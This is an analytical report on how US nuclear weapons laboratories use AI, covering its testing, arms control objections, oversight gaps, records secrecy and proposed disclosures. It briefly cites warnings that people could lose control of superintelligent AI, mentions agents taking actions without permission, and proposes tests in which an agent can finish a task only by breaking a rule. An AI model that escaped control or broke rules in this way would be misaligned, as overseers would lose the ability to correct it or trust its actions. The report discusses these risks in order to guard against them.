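The people Keating met at Los Alamos in January 2026 were not very worried. "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all," said Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, referring to the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run a particle accelerator, called AI "just more math". Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, had no "p(doom)", the AI industry's term for a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and could not recall ever discussing one with colleagues.

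These views fit the work these people do. Scheinker can see fairly quickly whether a suggested setting improves the accelerator's beam. Webster has watched computing go from primitive to indispensable over four decades without a machine taking over. Weapons staff are used to handling dangerous things under strict procedures, and in January they were mainly judging tools they already had. Senior officials also have reason to sound calm when showing a reporter around. Fairchild's comment suggests that the subject had not come up, so it does not show that anyone had examined it and found little to fear.

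Opinions at the laboratory differed. In March 2025 Jason Pruet, who then directed the same AI office, said in *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025) that "we don't fully understand" the technology. He noted that many respected people saw enormous risks for humanity, and he thought managing them might require new international agreements.

By September 2026, people in the AI companies were giving much starker warnings. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), joined the company's board that month. If developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it," he wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Yildirim reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the government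 to slow AI development.

People in these companies see more capable models before the public does, and they are trying to predict what the next few generations will do. Axios explains that an insider who gives a p(doom) of 10 percent may be expressing great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The figure is not a measured failure rate like an aircraft's.

Both groups could be right, since Webster was talking about tools in use at Los Alamos and Christiano about a system that nobody has built. The disagreement matters in practice when a laboratory replaces a chatbot with agents running on a much newer model. Some Los Alamos staff compared people who fear AI to the Manhattan Project scientists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Those scientists could use known physics to calculate whether it would, but Pruet said that AI researchers have "no predictive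 ability" about what a model trained with ten times more computing will do.

*Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026) calls for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn more about each other's fields. Laboratory staff would benefit from detailed accounts of the 2026 incidents, and AI researchers would benefit from seeing how the laboratories check a calculation before they trust it.

### The checks that exist

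The strongest checks are those the laboratories already use to certify weapons: comparing codes with old test results, running experiments, and weighing margins against uncertainties. A program that AI helped write should have to pass the same comparisons as one a person wrote. These checks work best when an error changes a result that scientists can measure. They are weaker for new designs, and they would not reveal that an AI agent had read a file it should not have.

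Rules specifically for AI are newer and leave large gaps. The Department of Energy's December 2025 policy makes users responsible for any model output they use and requires them to check it in proportion to the risk. High-impact uses need approval from the department's chief AI officer. But the policy's exemptions for research and national security systems exclude much of the weapons laboratories' work, and it keeps contractors under existing rules.

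The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) applies to NNSA and requires documentation and contract safeguards for AI purchases. Its purpose is to carry out a White House budget office memo on "unbiased AI", so it probably contains little about errors in weapons physics. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, restricts NNSA's AI spending to the agency's nuclear security missions but sets no standard for how well a model must perform.

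NSPM-11 could fill part of the gap. It ordered a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and standard methods for testing such systems within 120 days, by 3 October. It is not publicly known whether officials met either deadline. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift towards prioritising fast adoption, though its testing requirements show that some caution remains.

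Pistillo and colleagues propose testing each model in conditions like those of its actual job, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. The laboratories are well equipped to do this. They could plant a false reading in a practice archive, or give an agent a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, then record what the agent does. NNSA could publish the number of such tests and the failure rates without revealing anything about a weapon.

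## Arms control and nonproliferation objections

An AI model that worked perfectly inside a weapons laboratory could still make the world more dangerous if it helped the United States build weapons that other countries felt they had to respond to. Arms control groups have written more about AI in launch decisions than in warhead research, so several critics have each made only part of the case against the laboratories' use of AI.

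### What the United States has promised

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), agreed in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Its other members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and on "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date". The article sets no deadline and does not forbid countries from improving their existing weapons.

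The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five nuclear powers interpret this as a ban on any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, so experiments that stop short of one are legal. The treaty has 188 signatures but is not in force, because nine countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Signatories are still supposed to respect its purpose. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), the five nuclear powers agreed in 2016 that a test explosion would defeat that purpose.

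The American moratorium on nuclear testing, which dates from 1992, is a national policy that a president could abandon. President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, which US officials accuse of secretly carrying out very small tests. Nobody has independently confirmed those accusations.

None of these commitments mentions computation. The closest any comes is the CTBT's preamble, which lists ending the development of advanced new types of nuclear weapons as one benefit of a test ban. A country that designed such a weapon entirely by simulation would comply with the ban but defeat one of its purposes.

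### New designs without tests

One objection starts from that gap:

1. Countries hesitate to rely on a warhead design they have never exploded.
2. The test ban therefore holds back new designs.
3. AI could make simulations good enough for a country to trust an untested design.
4. AI could therefore weaken the test ban's effect without anyone breaking it.

A joint statement by nongovernmental groups, published by the Arms Control Association, supports the first half of this argument. It credits the ban with impeding "new and more advanced nuclear warhead designs". In 1998, Paine and McKinzie applied similar reasoning to ASCI's "virtual testing".

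The laboratories can reply that better simulation removes a reason to test. Their directors report every year on whether they need a nuclear explosion to be sure of the stockpile. As long as they say no, a president who wants to test has no technical case. This matters because an American test would probably help other countries more than it would help the United States. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that specialists expect other countries to follow if the United States resumes full tests, and to use the chance to catch up. The United States has data from 1,054 explosions, and China has data from about 45. But Trump's stated reason for testing is what other countries are doing, which better simulation does not change.

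The third premise can also be disputed, because certifying a warhead takes experimental data, and AI cannot produce data about nuclear explosions that nobody has set off. Scientific American notes that the new data for the Genesis Mission will not come from nuclear tests, "at least for now". This argument is convincing for a radically new warhead, because the uncertainty would be large however many designs a model had searched.

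The two replies are in tension, however. Simulations good enough to make tests unnecessary are probably good enough to support some new designs. If simulations fall short of that standard, AI could keep giving the laboratories promising designs that somebody will eventually want to test.

The objection is strongest for weapons that differ only moderately from tested ones, and NNSA is moving toward such weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico watchdog, obtained and published a February 2026 memo from David Beck, who runs the agency's weapons programmes. Its objectives include "modular, reusable weapon designs", meant to cut the time needed to modify the stockpile "from decades to years". Designs assembled from familiar parts stay close to the old test data, so the test ban restrains them least.

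### Shorter design cycles

A second worry is that if the United States can produce new weapons faster, Russia and China may accelerate their own programmes before they know what the Americans are building, and diplomats will have less time to agree on limits. Greg Mello, director of the Los Alamos Study Group, called the plans in Beck's memo "arms racing, pure and simple" and predicted that Russia and China would react.

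Mello had attended an industry conference on nuclear weapons the month before. The Los Alamos Study Group's *U.S. nuclear warhead agency to "go fast" to fill "deterrence gaps"* (2026) reports that officials there said NNSA intended to use AI throughout warhead design and production. They also said that Los Alamos and Livermore had each made warhead design computation 20 times faster, and that NNSA expected the total time to design and develop a weapon to fall by a factor of two to three.

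Faster computation is unlikely to account for most of that saving. Making only one part of a project 20 times faster would halve the total time if that part originally took up 53 percent of it, and would cut the total to a third if it took up 70 percent. Warhead projects also involve years of manufacturing and physical testing. NNSA is counting on other changes too, such as looser regulation and new certification methods. The objectives that the watchdog quotes mention AI only as one way to cut overheads.

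The best reply to the objection is therefore that AI does not control how fast new weapons can be built. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) reports that Los Alamos will be the only site producing plutonium pits until 2035. The Study Group says the lab made only one in 2025, though the law requires 30 in 2026. Some new weapons could reuse old pits, but a large and varied new arsenal would need new ones, however quickly computers could design the weapons.

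This reply is sound on when weapons will arrive, but rivals also respond to plans. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA requested $499 million for a "rapid and advanced capabilities" programme in fiscal year 2027, up from $305 million for the offices it combines. A separate budget line suggests three new designs, one of them probably a bomb for attacking buried bunkers. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) cites a chart from NNSA's Kansas City site that also shows three future weapons. A military planner in Beijing who reads these documents cannot measure how much AI is contributing and has reason to assume it is a lot.

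People at the laboratories see the race differently. Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, argue that AI threatens the assumptions behind American defences and that NNSA's laboratories must adapt. On this view, forgoing AI would leave the United States less prepared without stopping anyone else. This is a strong argument for studying what AI makes possible, including for an enemy, but a weaker one for new warheads, which may do nothing about an AI-enabled cyberattack. NNSA's Brandon Williams defends new weapons directly, as a way to discourage rivals from competing, while Mello expects them to encourage competition. The policy is less than two years old, so there is little evidence yet for either prediction.

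### Design skill that spreads

Knowledge of weapon design could leave the laboratories inside a model or with employees who change jobs. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data will carry some of it in its weights, where an attacker might extract it. They also argue that governments have not adapted export controls on nuclear equipment, software and data to this risk, and that AI companies lack the expertise to recognise nuclear secrets or manage their misuse.

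Guerra and Khlaaf cite OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories as a case in which the company would have to receive secrets, through training or users' questions. This appears to be wrong for Venado, because the laboratory runs its own copy of o3 and its questions stay on site. The argument about weights is sound, but Restricted Data law already covers any file that contains weapons secrets, whoever made it. Their case is stronger for civilian nuclear work, the main subject of their report. Companies want AI to draft licence applications for reactors, and Microsoft has said that this requires "project specific data" as well as old documents. Some civilian knowledge, particularly about enriching uranium, is useful for making bombs.

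Staff are already moving from the laboratories to AI companies. Jason Pruet, who used to direct Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, appears as a member of OpenAI in a July 2026 photograph that accompanies Kimball (2026), *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Nothing suggests that Pruet has disclosed anything secret, and people who have held clearances must protect what they learned for life. But they can take unclassified skills with them, such as how to connect a language model to a simulation code. Anyone can also learn these skills from the laboratories' publications. Los Alamos has released the code of its research agent, so a foreign weapons designer could download it.

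The usual reply is that knowledge is not the main barrier to a bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on scarce materials found in few places. This reply largely holds for terrorists and for countries that cannot produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium. But AI may also help a country produce the material, as Allison and Herzog argue, and the reply does not address countries that already have it. North Korea, for example, does not need help to get plutonium, but it could use help to make a warhead smaller or more reliable.

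### AI for catching cheats

The same tools can help find secret weapons programmes, the aim of one of the first Genesis challenges. NNSA (2026) announced in September that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. Measurements from such experiments could help train a model to distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

How much this could achieve depends on the available evidence. The United States alleges that China carried out a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The international monitoring system recorded a seismic event that day, but the Arms Control Association describes the data as inconclusive. A better model might extract more information from a weak signal, but it cannot recover what the instruments did not record. False alarms are also a problem. A model that examined 10,000 small tremors a year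 and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them would raise ten false alarms a year.

Inspectors could settle many such cases by visiting the site, but the CTBT allows short-notice inspections only once it is in force. Other governments also have to believe a model's result. If the United States used an American model with secret training data to accuse China of cheating, Chinese officials would dismiss the accusation, and neutral countries could not check it.

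Inspectors verifying disarmament may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. A model trained to recognise warheads could make this check for them, but its weights might reveal the design. The benefit of AI for detection therefore depends on access and trust. It also does not automatically offset the other objections, because a country can build better detectors without using AI to design weapons.

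### The disarmament bargain

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament negotiations, and in return countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. Those countries have less reason to keep their commitment if the nuclear powers appear to have abandoned theirs. A programme that uses AI to design and build new warheads in a fraction of the usual time looks like preparation to keep nuclear weapons for a long time.

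The US government can answer that Article VI requires negotiation and does not ban research or modernisation. It can add that it has retired most of its Cold War stockpile and wants talks with more countries. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, calling for a new system of agreements that covers all of Russia's nuclear weapons.

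This answer is legally respectable, but it has become politically hard to believe. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The NPT's members then failed to agree on a final document at their regular review, for the third time in a row. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers had insisted on removing any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to discuss them urgently. DOE's plans for AI in weapon design give other countries one more reason to doubt that the United States intends to disarm, though AI did not cause any of this and giving it up would not repair the bargain.

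### Other countries' weapons programmes

It is largely unclear how much China, Russia, Britain and France use AI to design warheads. Their public statements on AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern who decides to launch. Kimball lists a joint British, French and American paper from 2022, an agreement in principle between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, and a Russian report to the 2026 NPT review. All three affirm human control but would not prevent a laboratory from using AI to design a weapon.

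All four countries have reason to be interested in AI for warhead design, because they too rely on simulation in place of acknowledged tests. They would not need an AI company's cooperation, since they could run a freely downloadable model on a classified computer, as the American laboratories have done in experiments. Britain may also receive some American methods lawfully, because a 1958 agreement lets it exchange warhead design information with the United States. All this makes such work likely but does not show how advanced it is. American officials who say they must keep up with a rival's AI-designed warheads should therefore have to explain what they know.

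### The trouble with nuclear analogies

American officials often describe AI as a new atomic bomb. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and the order that launched Genesis made the same comparison. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. It considers who is in command, what safety means, and the Manhattan Project itself.

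Gibbons finds the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI partly useful for thinking about command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a powerful model, so each holds a great deal of power over everyone else. But a nuclear strike kills people directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Releasing a general-purpose tool that the public can then improve also has no equivalent in nuclear weapons. Gibbons wants policy to give the government time to deal with these dangers.

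The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 discussion in Washington among more than 60 specialists. They observed that governments developed and controlled nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI, and they doubted that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that countries should learn to govern AI at home before they attempt international agreements.

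These are good reasons not to copy the NPT for AI in general. They are weaker inside a weapons laboratory, where AI is part of nuclear weapons work, so no analogy to nuclear weapons is needed. A treaty that limited warheads would also limit AI-designed ones.

### Proposals for limits and openness

Most current proposals do not cover warhead design. A United Nations resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear powers to publish policies that keep AI in command systems under human control. Kimball wants these countries to report regularly to an international group of experts on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and to accept independent audits. The Washington specialists thought AI in weapons research might be less risky than AI that advises on launches. That is right about the danger of a mistaken launch, but it does not address the worry about an arms race. After the meeting, the Federation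 of American Scientists listed policy options for discussion, including a dedicated testing regime for AI in nuclear systems and a way to report incidents. Both could cover the laboratories.

A ban on using AI to design warheads would be almost impossible to verify, because the work happens on closed computers and the same software designs fusion capsules. Limits on the resulting weapons are more practical. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear powers freeze their strategic launchers, such as missile silos and bombers, at current numbers: just under 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, and 96 for Britain and France together. Other countries can count most of these by satellite. A freeze would limit how many new warheads each country could deliver, though countries could still put them on old missiles.

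Visits to test sites would address the fear of secret explosions. Nongovernmental groups proposed voluntary measures of this kind in 2005, when some governments thought them premature. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration was pressing China for visits to each other's nuclear sites. If the two countries agree, each could add a short declaration stating whether it uses AI in warhead design and whether a person must approve every design change. Neither could fully check the other's declaration, but lying would carry some risk of exposure, and planners would have better information than a guess if the declaration were true.

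## Public oversight of classified AI work

The public cannot inspect AI models on classified networks, so it depends on officials who can. Several oversight bodies have the right to inspect these models, but none appears to have published a review of an AI company's agreement with a weapons laboratory.

| Who is looking | Access to secrets | What they can force |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Yes, in closed briefings | Testimony, documents and conditions on money |
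| DOE Inspector General | Yes | Documents, but not changes |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Yes | Documents, if necessary by suing, but not changes |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Yes, where nuclear safety requires it | Normally a public answer from DOE |
| Groups that sue over environmental reviews | No | A halt to some work until the review is done |
| People who request records | No | Release of whatever the law does not protect |
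| Readers of company reports | No | Nothing |

### Congress and GAO

The armed services committees write the laws that authorise NNSA's programmes, and the appropriations committees decide what DOE may spend. Both can question officials in closed session. Members may not repeat classified details in public, and a senator in the minority can usually ask for documents but not subpoena them.

Congress has done little in public about AI at the laboratories beyond limiting what NNSA may spend AI money on and questioning Darío Gil about the Genesis Mission. It has questioned the Defense Department more sharply. In July 2026, Senator Warren, a Democrat, complained to the department that it was putting AI on classified systems while giving "virtually no details" of the contracts (Warren, 2026). The department had announced agreements with eight companies in May.

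In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking DOE's Inspector General to examine the laboratory rules DOE announced in August. DOE had revised 46 directives and cancelled four. The letter objects that the changes eliminate standardised reporting of accidents and injuries. It does not mention AI, but those reports are one place where an outside investigator might have learned that an AI-drafted work plan contributed to an accident.

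GAO audits agencies for Congress, often at a committee's request, but agencies do not have to follow its recommendations. Its 1999 audit of ASCI showed how useful GAO can be on a technical subject, but it does not appear to have done a similar audit of AI models at the laboratories. GAO did mention AI in a July 2026 report on NNSA's research facilities, as one of the technologies that might change which buildings the agency needs.

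GAO's other recent work suggests that NNSA has fewer people to oversee its contractors. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reports GAO's finding that the agency had lost more staff than it had recently gained. These losses also weaken outside audits, which usually start from what an agency's own staff have noticed and written down.

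### The Inspector General

DOE's Inspector General works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The office can demand documents and investigate crimes, but DOE can reject its advice. An acting official was running the office in November 2026.

The most relevant audit is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), which covers AI in DOE's intelligence office. The office had met one of the 13 legal requirements that the auditors examined. Eleven of the others depended on the Director of National Intelligence, who had mostly not yet asked the office for input. The audit left out AI that other intelligence agencies pay the laboratories to develop for them.

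The audit reported that the intelligence office had worked with NNSA so that Restricted Data could be used on approved computers that host AI models, which is more than most of the official announcements disclose about nuclear secrets. The auditors did not identify the computers or the models. They finished their work in October 2024, three months before OpenAI announced its agreement with the laboratories.

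A year later the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) listed AI among the department's main challenges and called for a comprehensive framework to govern it. DOE was then writing an AI strategy and compliance plan. Getting the laboratories to follow them may be hard, because officials at some sites had resisted cybersecurity instructions from headquarters as "unfunded mandates", and some took direction only from their local federal office. The Inspector General also criticised NNSA for developing a $90 million safety-reporting system without setting measures of success or deciding how users would judge whether it worked, and an AI purchase could easily have the same problems.

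The DOE Office of Inspector General withheld a third report because it contained sensitive unclassified information. The public summary, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), reports that DOE had outdated contract terms and no complete inventory of its information systems. DOE accepted all 11 recommendations. If headquarters lacks a full list of its systems, it probably also lacks a full list of the AI models running on them.

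### The safety board and environmental law

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at DOE's roughly 100 defence nuclear facilities, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). It oversees dangers to workers and neighbours, such as a plutonium fire, but the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves. Its remit would therefore cover a safety analysis that a language model drafted for a plutonium building, but not a chatbot on a supercomputer. DOE wants AI to draft such analyses under Genesis.

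DOE has never had to follow the board's recommendations, but it must respond publicly to formal ones. The five-seat board lost its quorum in early 2025 and fell to one member that October. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum the board could offer only nonbinding advice, which means it can no longer require DOE to respond publicly.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is also losing access to information. In April 2026 it reminded the Energy Secretary that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to the information it considers necessary (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). DOE explicitly refused eight requests in the first half of the year, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. As a result, the board could not evaluate electrical testers that help protect nuclear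 explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas. In its July report to Congress, the board traced some refusals to a March memorandum from DOE's leaders (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board has also had trouble getting operational databases and schedules of very hazardous work.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's AI policy, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), governs only how its staff use the technology. The board does not appear to have published anything on AI at the sites it oversees, and with one member and shrinking access, it is poorly placed to start.

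Environmental law can provide stronger oversight. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before committing to them, and opponents can sue if the study is inadequate. In September 2024 a court ruled that NNSA had not properly studied the effects of its plans to make plutonium pits. NNSA may not bring special nuclear material into the planned factory in South Carolina or install classified equipment there until it completes a nationwide review, due by March 2027.

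The public could learn from a similar review how much electricity and water a new AI data centre on DOE land would use. DOE identified 16 possible sites for such centres in 2025. But reviewers would have little reason to consider what a model is for or how often it makes mistakes, and loading a new model onto an existing supercomputer would probably not require a review.

### Why the records stay closed

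Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records and sue if it refuses. The agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts, so it cannot withhold a whole contract just because one paragraph is secret.

The Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another law requires the government to keep secret, including Restricted Data. A judge cannot order the release of such information just because the public would benefit. The exemption clearly covers a warhead dimension in a scientist's prompt, but it seems unlikely to cover the price of a software licence.

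Prices and technical details may instead fall under an exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm, at least if it normally keeps the information private and the government promised to do the same. AI companies normally keep most of their contract terms private.

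Another obstacle is that the Act applies to agencies, not to the companies that run the laboratories. DOE will release a contractor's records if the contract makes them government property, but its standard contract clause allows contractors to own some kinds of records, including many of their purchasing records. If Triad, which runs Los Alamos, obtained o3 as it would any other software, the Act might not cover the agreement. If NNSA signed the agreement, it would be an agency record. Outsiders do not know which of them signed it.

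Federal rules on AI also have a gap for classified systems. A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, tells most agencies to publish a yearly list of their AI uses. Even tiny agencies comply. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *AI Use Case Annual Inventory* (2025) is a short notice that it had nothing to report. The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, which by law include systems that agencies protect at all times because they hold classified information. DOE therefore does not have to list o3 on Venado or apply the memorandum's safeguards for high-impact uses to it. The exemption does not justify leaving SandiaAI Chat off the list, because that tool runs on an unclassified network.

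Companies can publish facts about their own products without waiting for a records request, unless a contract or secrecy law stops them. Anthropic released test results for its nuclear classifier, but OpenAI has not published how many nuclear security uses of its models it has reviewed or rejected. Companies also cannot report problems they have no way to observe, such as errors that o3 makes on a closed network.

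Some official silence about this work has no evident legal cause. For example, DOE headquarters, Los Alamos and Livermore did not respond when Scientific American asked about Genesis and nuclear weapons.

### What The Intercept's lawsuit revealed

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). It described the work in general terms, such as developing AI agents for national security missions. The news site The Intercept sued for the contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages.

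Many of the pages are heavily redacted, but they contain much that the announcement left out. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four agreements provide for information to flow both ways between the company and the military. The companies also agreed to forecast risks from their own future models, The Intercept reported. One of the documents concerns OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, so at least part of a contract for a classified system is now public.

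The most contested clause called for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely refuse a military request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the clause in a contract update labelled P00003. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and that the signed version did not contain it. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract but withdrew the confirmation hours later.

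It is therefore unclear whether the clause ever took effect, but OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by stating publicly that it had never agreed to such a term. No one has published an answer from the company to the same question about Los Alamos.

Some requests are less successful. When reporters asked about an Air Force laboratory's payments to a generative AI company, they received whole pages of redactions, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*.

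DOE, NNSA and the weapons laboratories do not appear to have released a comparable agreement with an AI company. The closest equivalent is probably Argonne's published rules for the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. They covered only a one-day event with unclassified questions, but they show that a laboratory can publish terms it has agreed with several competing AI companies.

### How much secrecy is justified

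There are good reasons to keep even some harmless-sounding facts secret. If a foreign intelligence service knows exactly which model a laboratory runs, it can practise attacks on its own copy or on the public version. A jump in the number of users on one project could reveal that a weapon has a problem. A detailed list of banned uses would hint at the permitted ones. Officials are also right to consider what such facts reveal in combination before publishing them.

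Companies also have reasonable concerns about disclosure. A firm that gave one laboratory a large discount would not want its other customers to know. If disclosure rules were too demanding, some companies might refuse to supply the laboratories, which would then have to rely on weaker models.

There is little public evidence that cleared overseers are examining the laboratories' AI work. This weakens the argument that the public does not need to see everything because those overseers can look on its behalf. The Inspector General's published AI audit concerned a different part of DOE, GAO has not published one on the laboratories' models, and the safety board cannot get records it is legally entitled to. The public cannot tell whether secret oversight is better than this suggests.

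The secrecy is also inconsistent. Los Alamos named o3 and the computer it runs on when it had good news to announce. Sandia has published its chatbot's user numbers, and NNSA posts much of its contract with Triad. If those disclosures were safe, it is hard to argue that disclosing the length of OpenAI's agreement would be dangerous. Officials and companies publish the facts that make a project look successful, but rarely those that would let anyone judge it. The White House took a similar approach to model safety in general in August 2026, when it was working with companies on secret safety measures (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

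Prompts, documents, results and unfixed weaknesses should therefore stay secret. The arguments for secrecy are much weaker for basic facts about contracts and performance, particularly if laboratories publish them as totals or after a delay.

### What the laboratories could publish

None of the following requires information about a weapon:

| Fact | What it would tell the public | How to limit the risk |
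|---|---|---|
| Who signed, the type of agreement, its dates and total value | Who is responsible and whether public money is involved | Leave out unit prices |
| Who may copy, alter or delete the model | Whether the company keeps any control of its weights | Leave out security measures |
| Model name and version | Whether staff are relying on an outdated model | Publish six months late |
| Number of users and questions | Whether people use the tool | Give yearly totals for a whole laboratory |
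| Banned uses, and exceptions to the company's usual policy | What each side has ruled out | Use broad categories |
| Number of uses the company reviewed and rejected | Whether the promised review happens | Give totals only |
| Whether anyone has trained the model on Restricted Data | Whether the weights may hold secrets | Answer yes or no |
| Number of incidents, by type and severity | Whether problems are growing | Publish after repairs, and combine small numbers |
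| Dates and subjects of outside audits | Whether anyone independent has looked | Keep the findings classified if necessary |

Incident counts would be the most useful of these and the easiest to misread. A laboratory would have to define an incident, for example as an answer that reached someone without a need-to-know, an action an agent took without permission, or a serious error that staff found only after using the result. It would also have to publish how much people used the system, since twelve incidents would be a rate of 3 per million in 4 million chatbot questions but 1,200 per million in 10,000 agent runs. Even then, a rise might only mean that staff had become better at reporting, so a laboratory that published honest figures could look worse than one that hardly checked for incidents.

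Congress would therefore do better to require the same figures from all three weapons laboratories than to let each volunteer its own. It could ask for a short annual public report, with a classified annex for the committees. GAO staff with the right clearances could then compare a sample of the figures with the laboratories' logs and contracts, and publish whether they matched.
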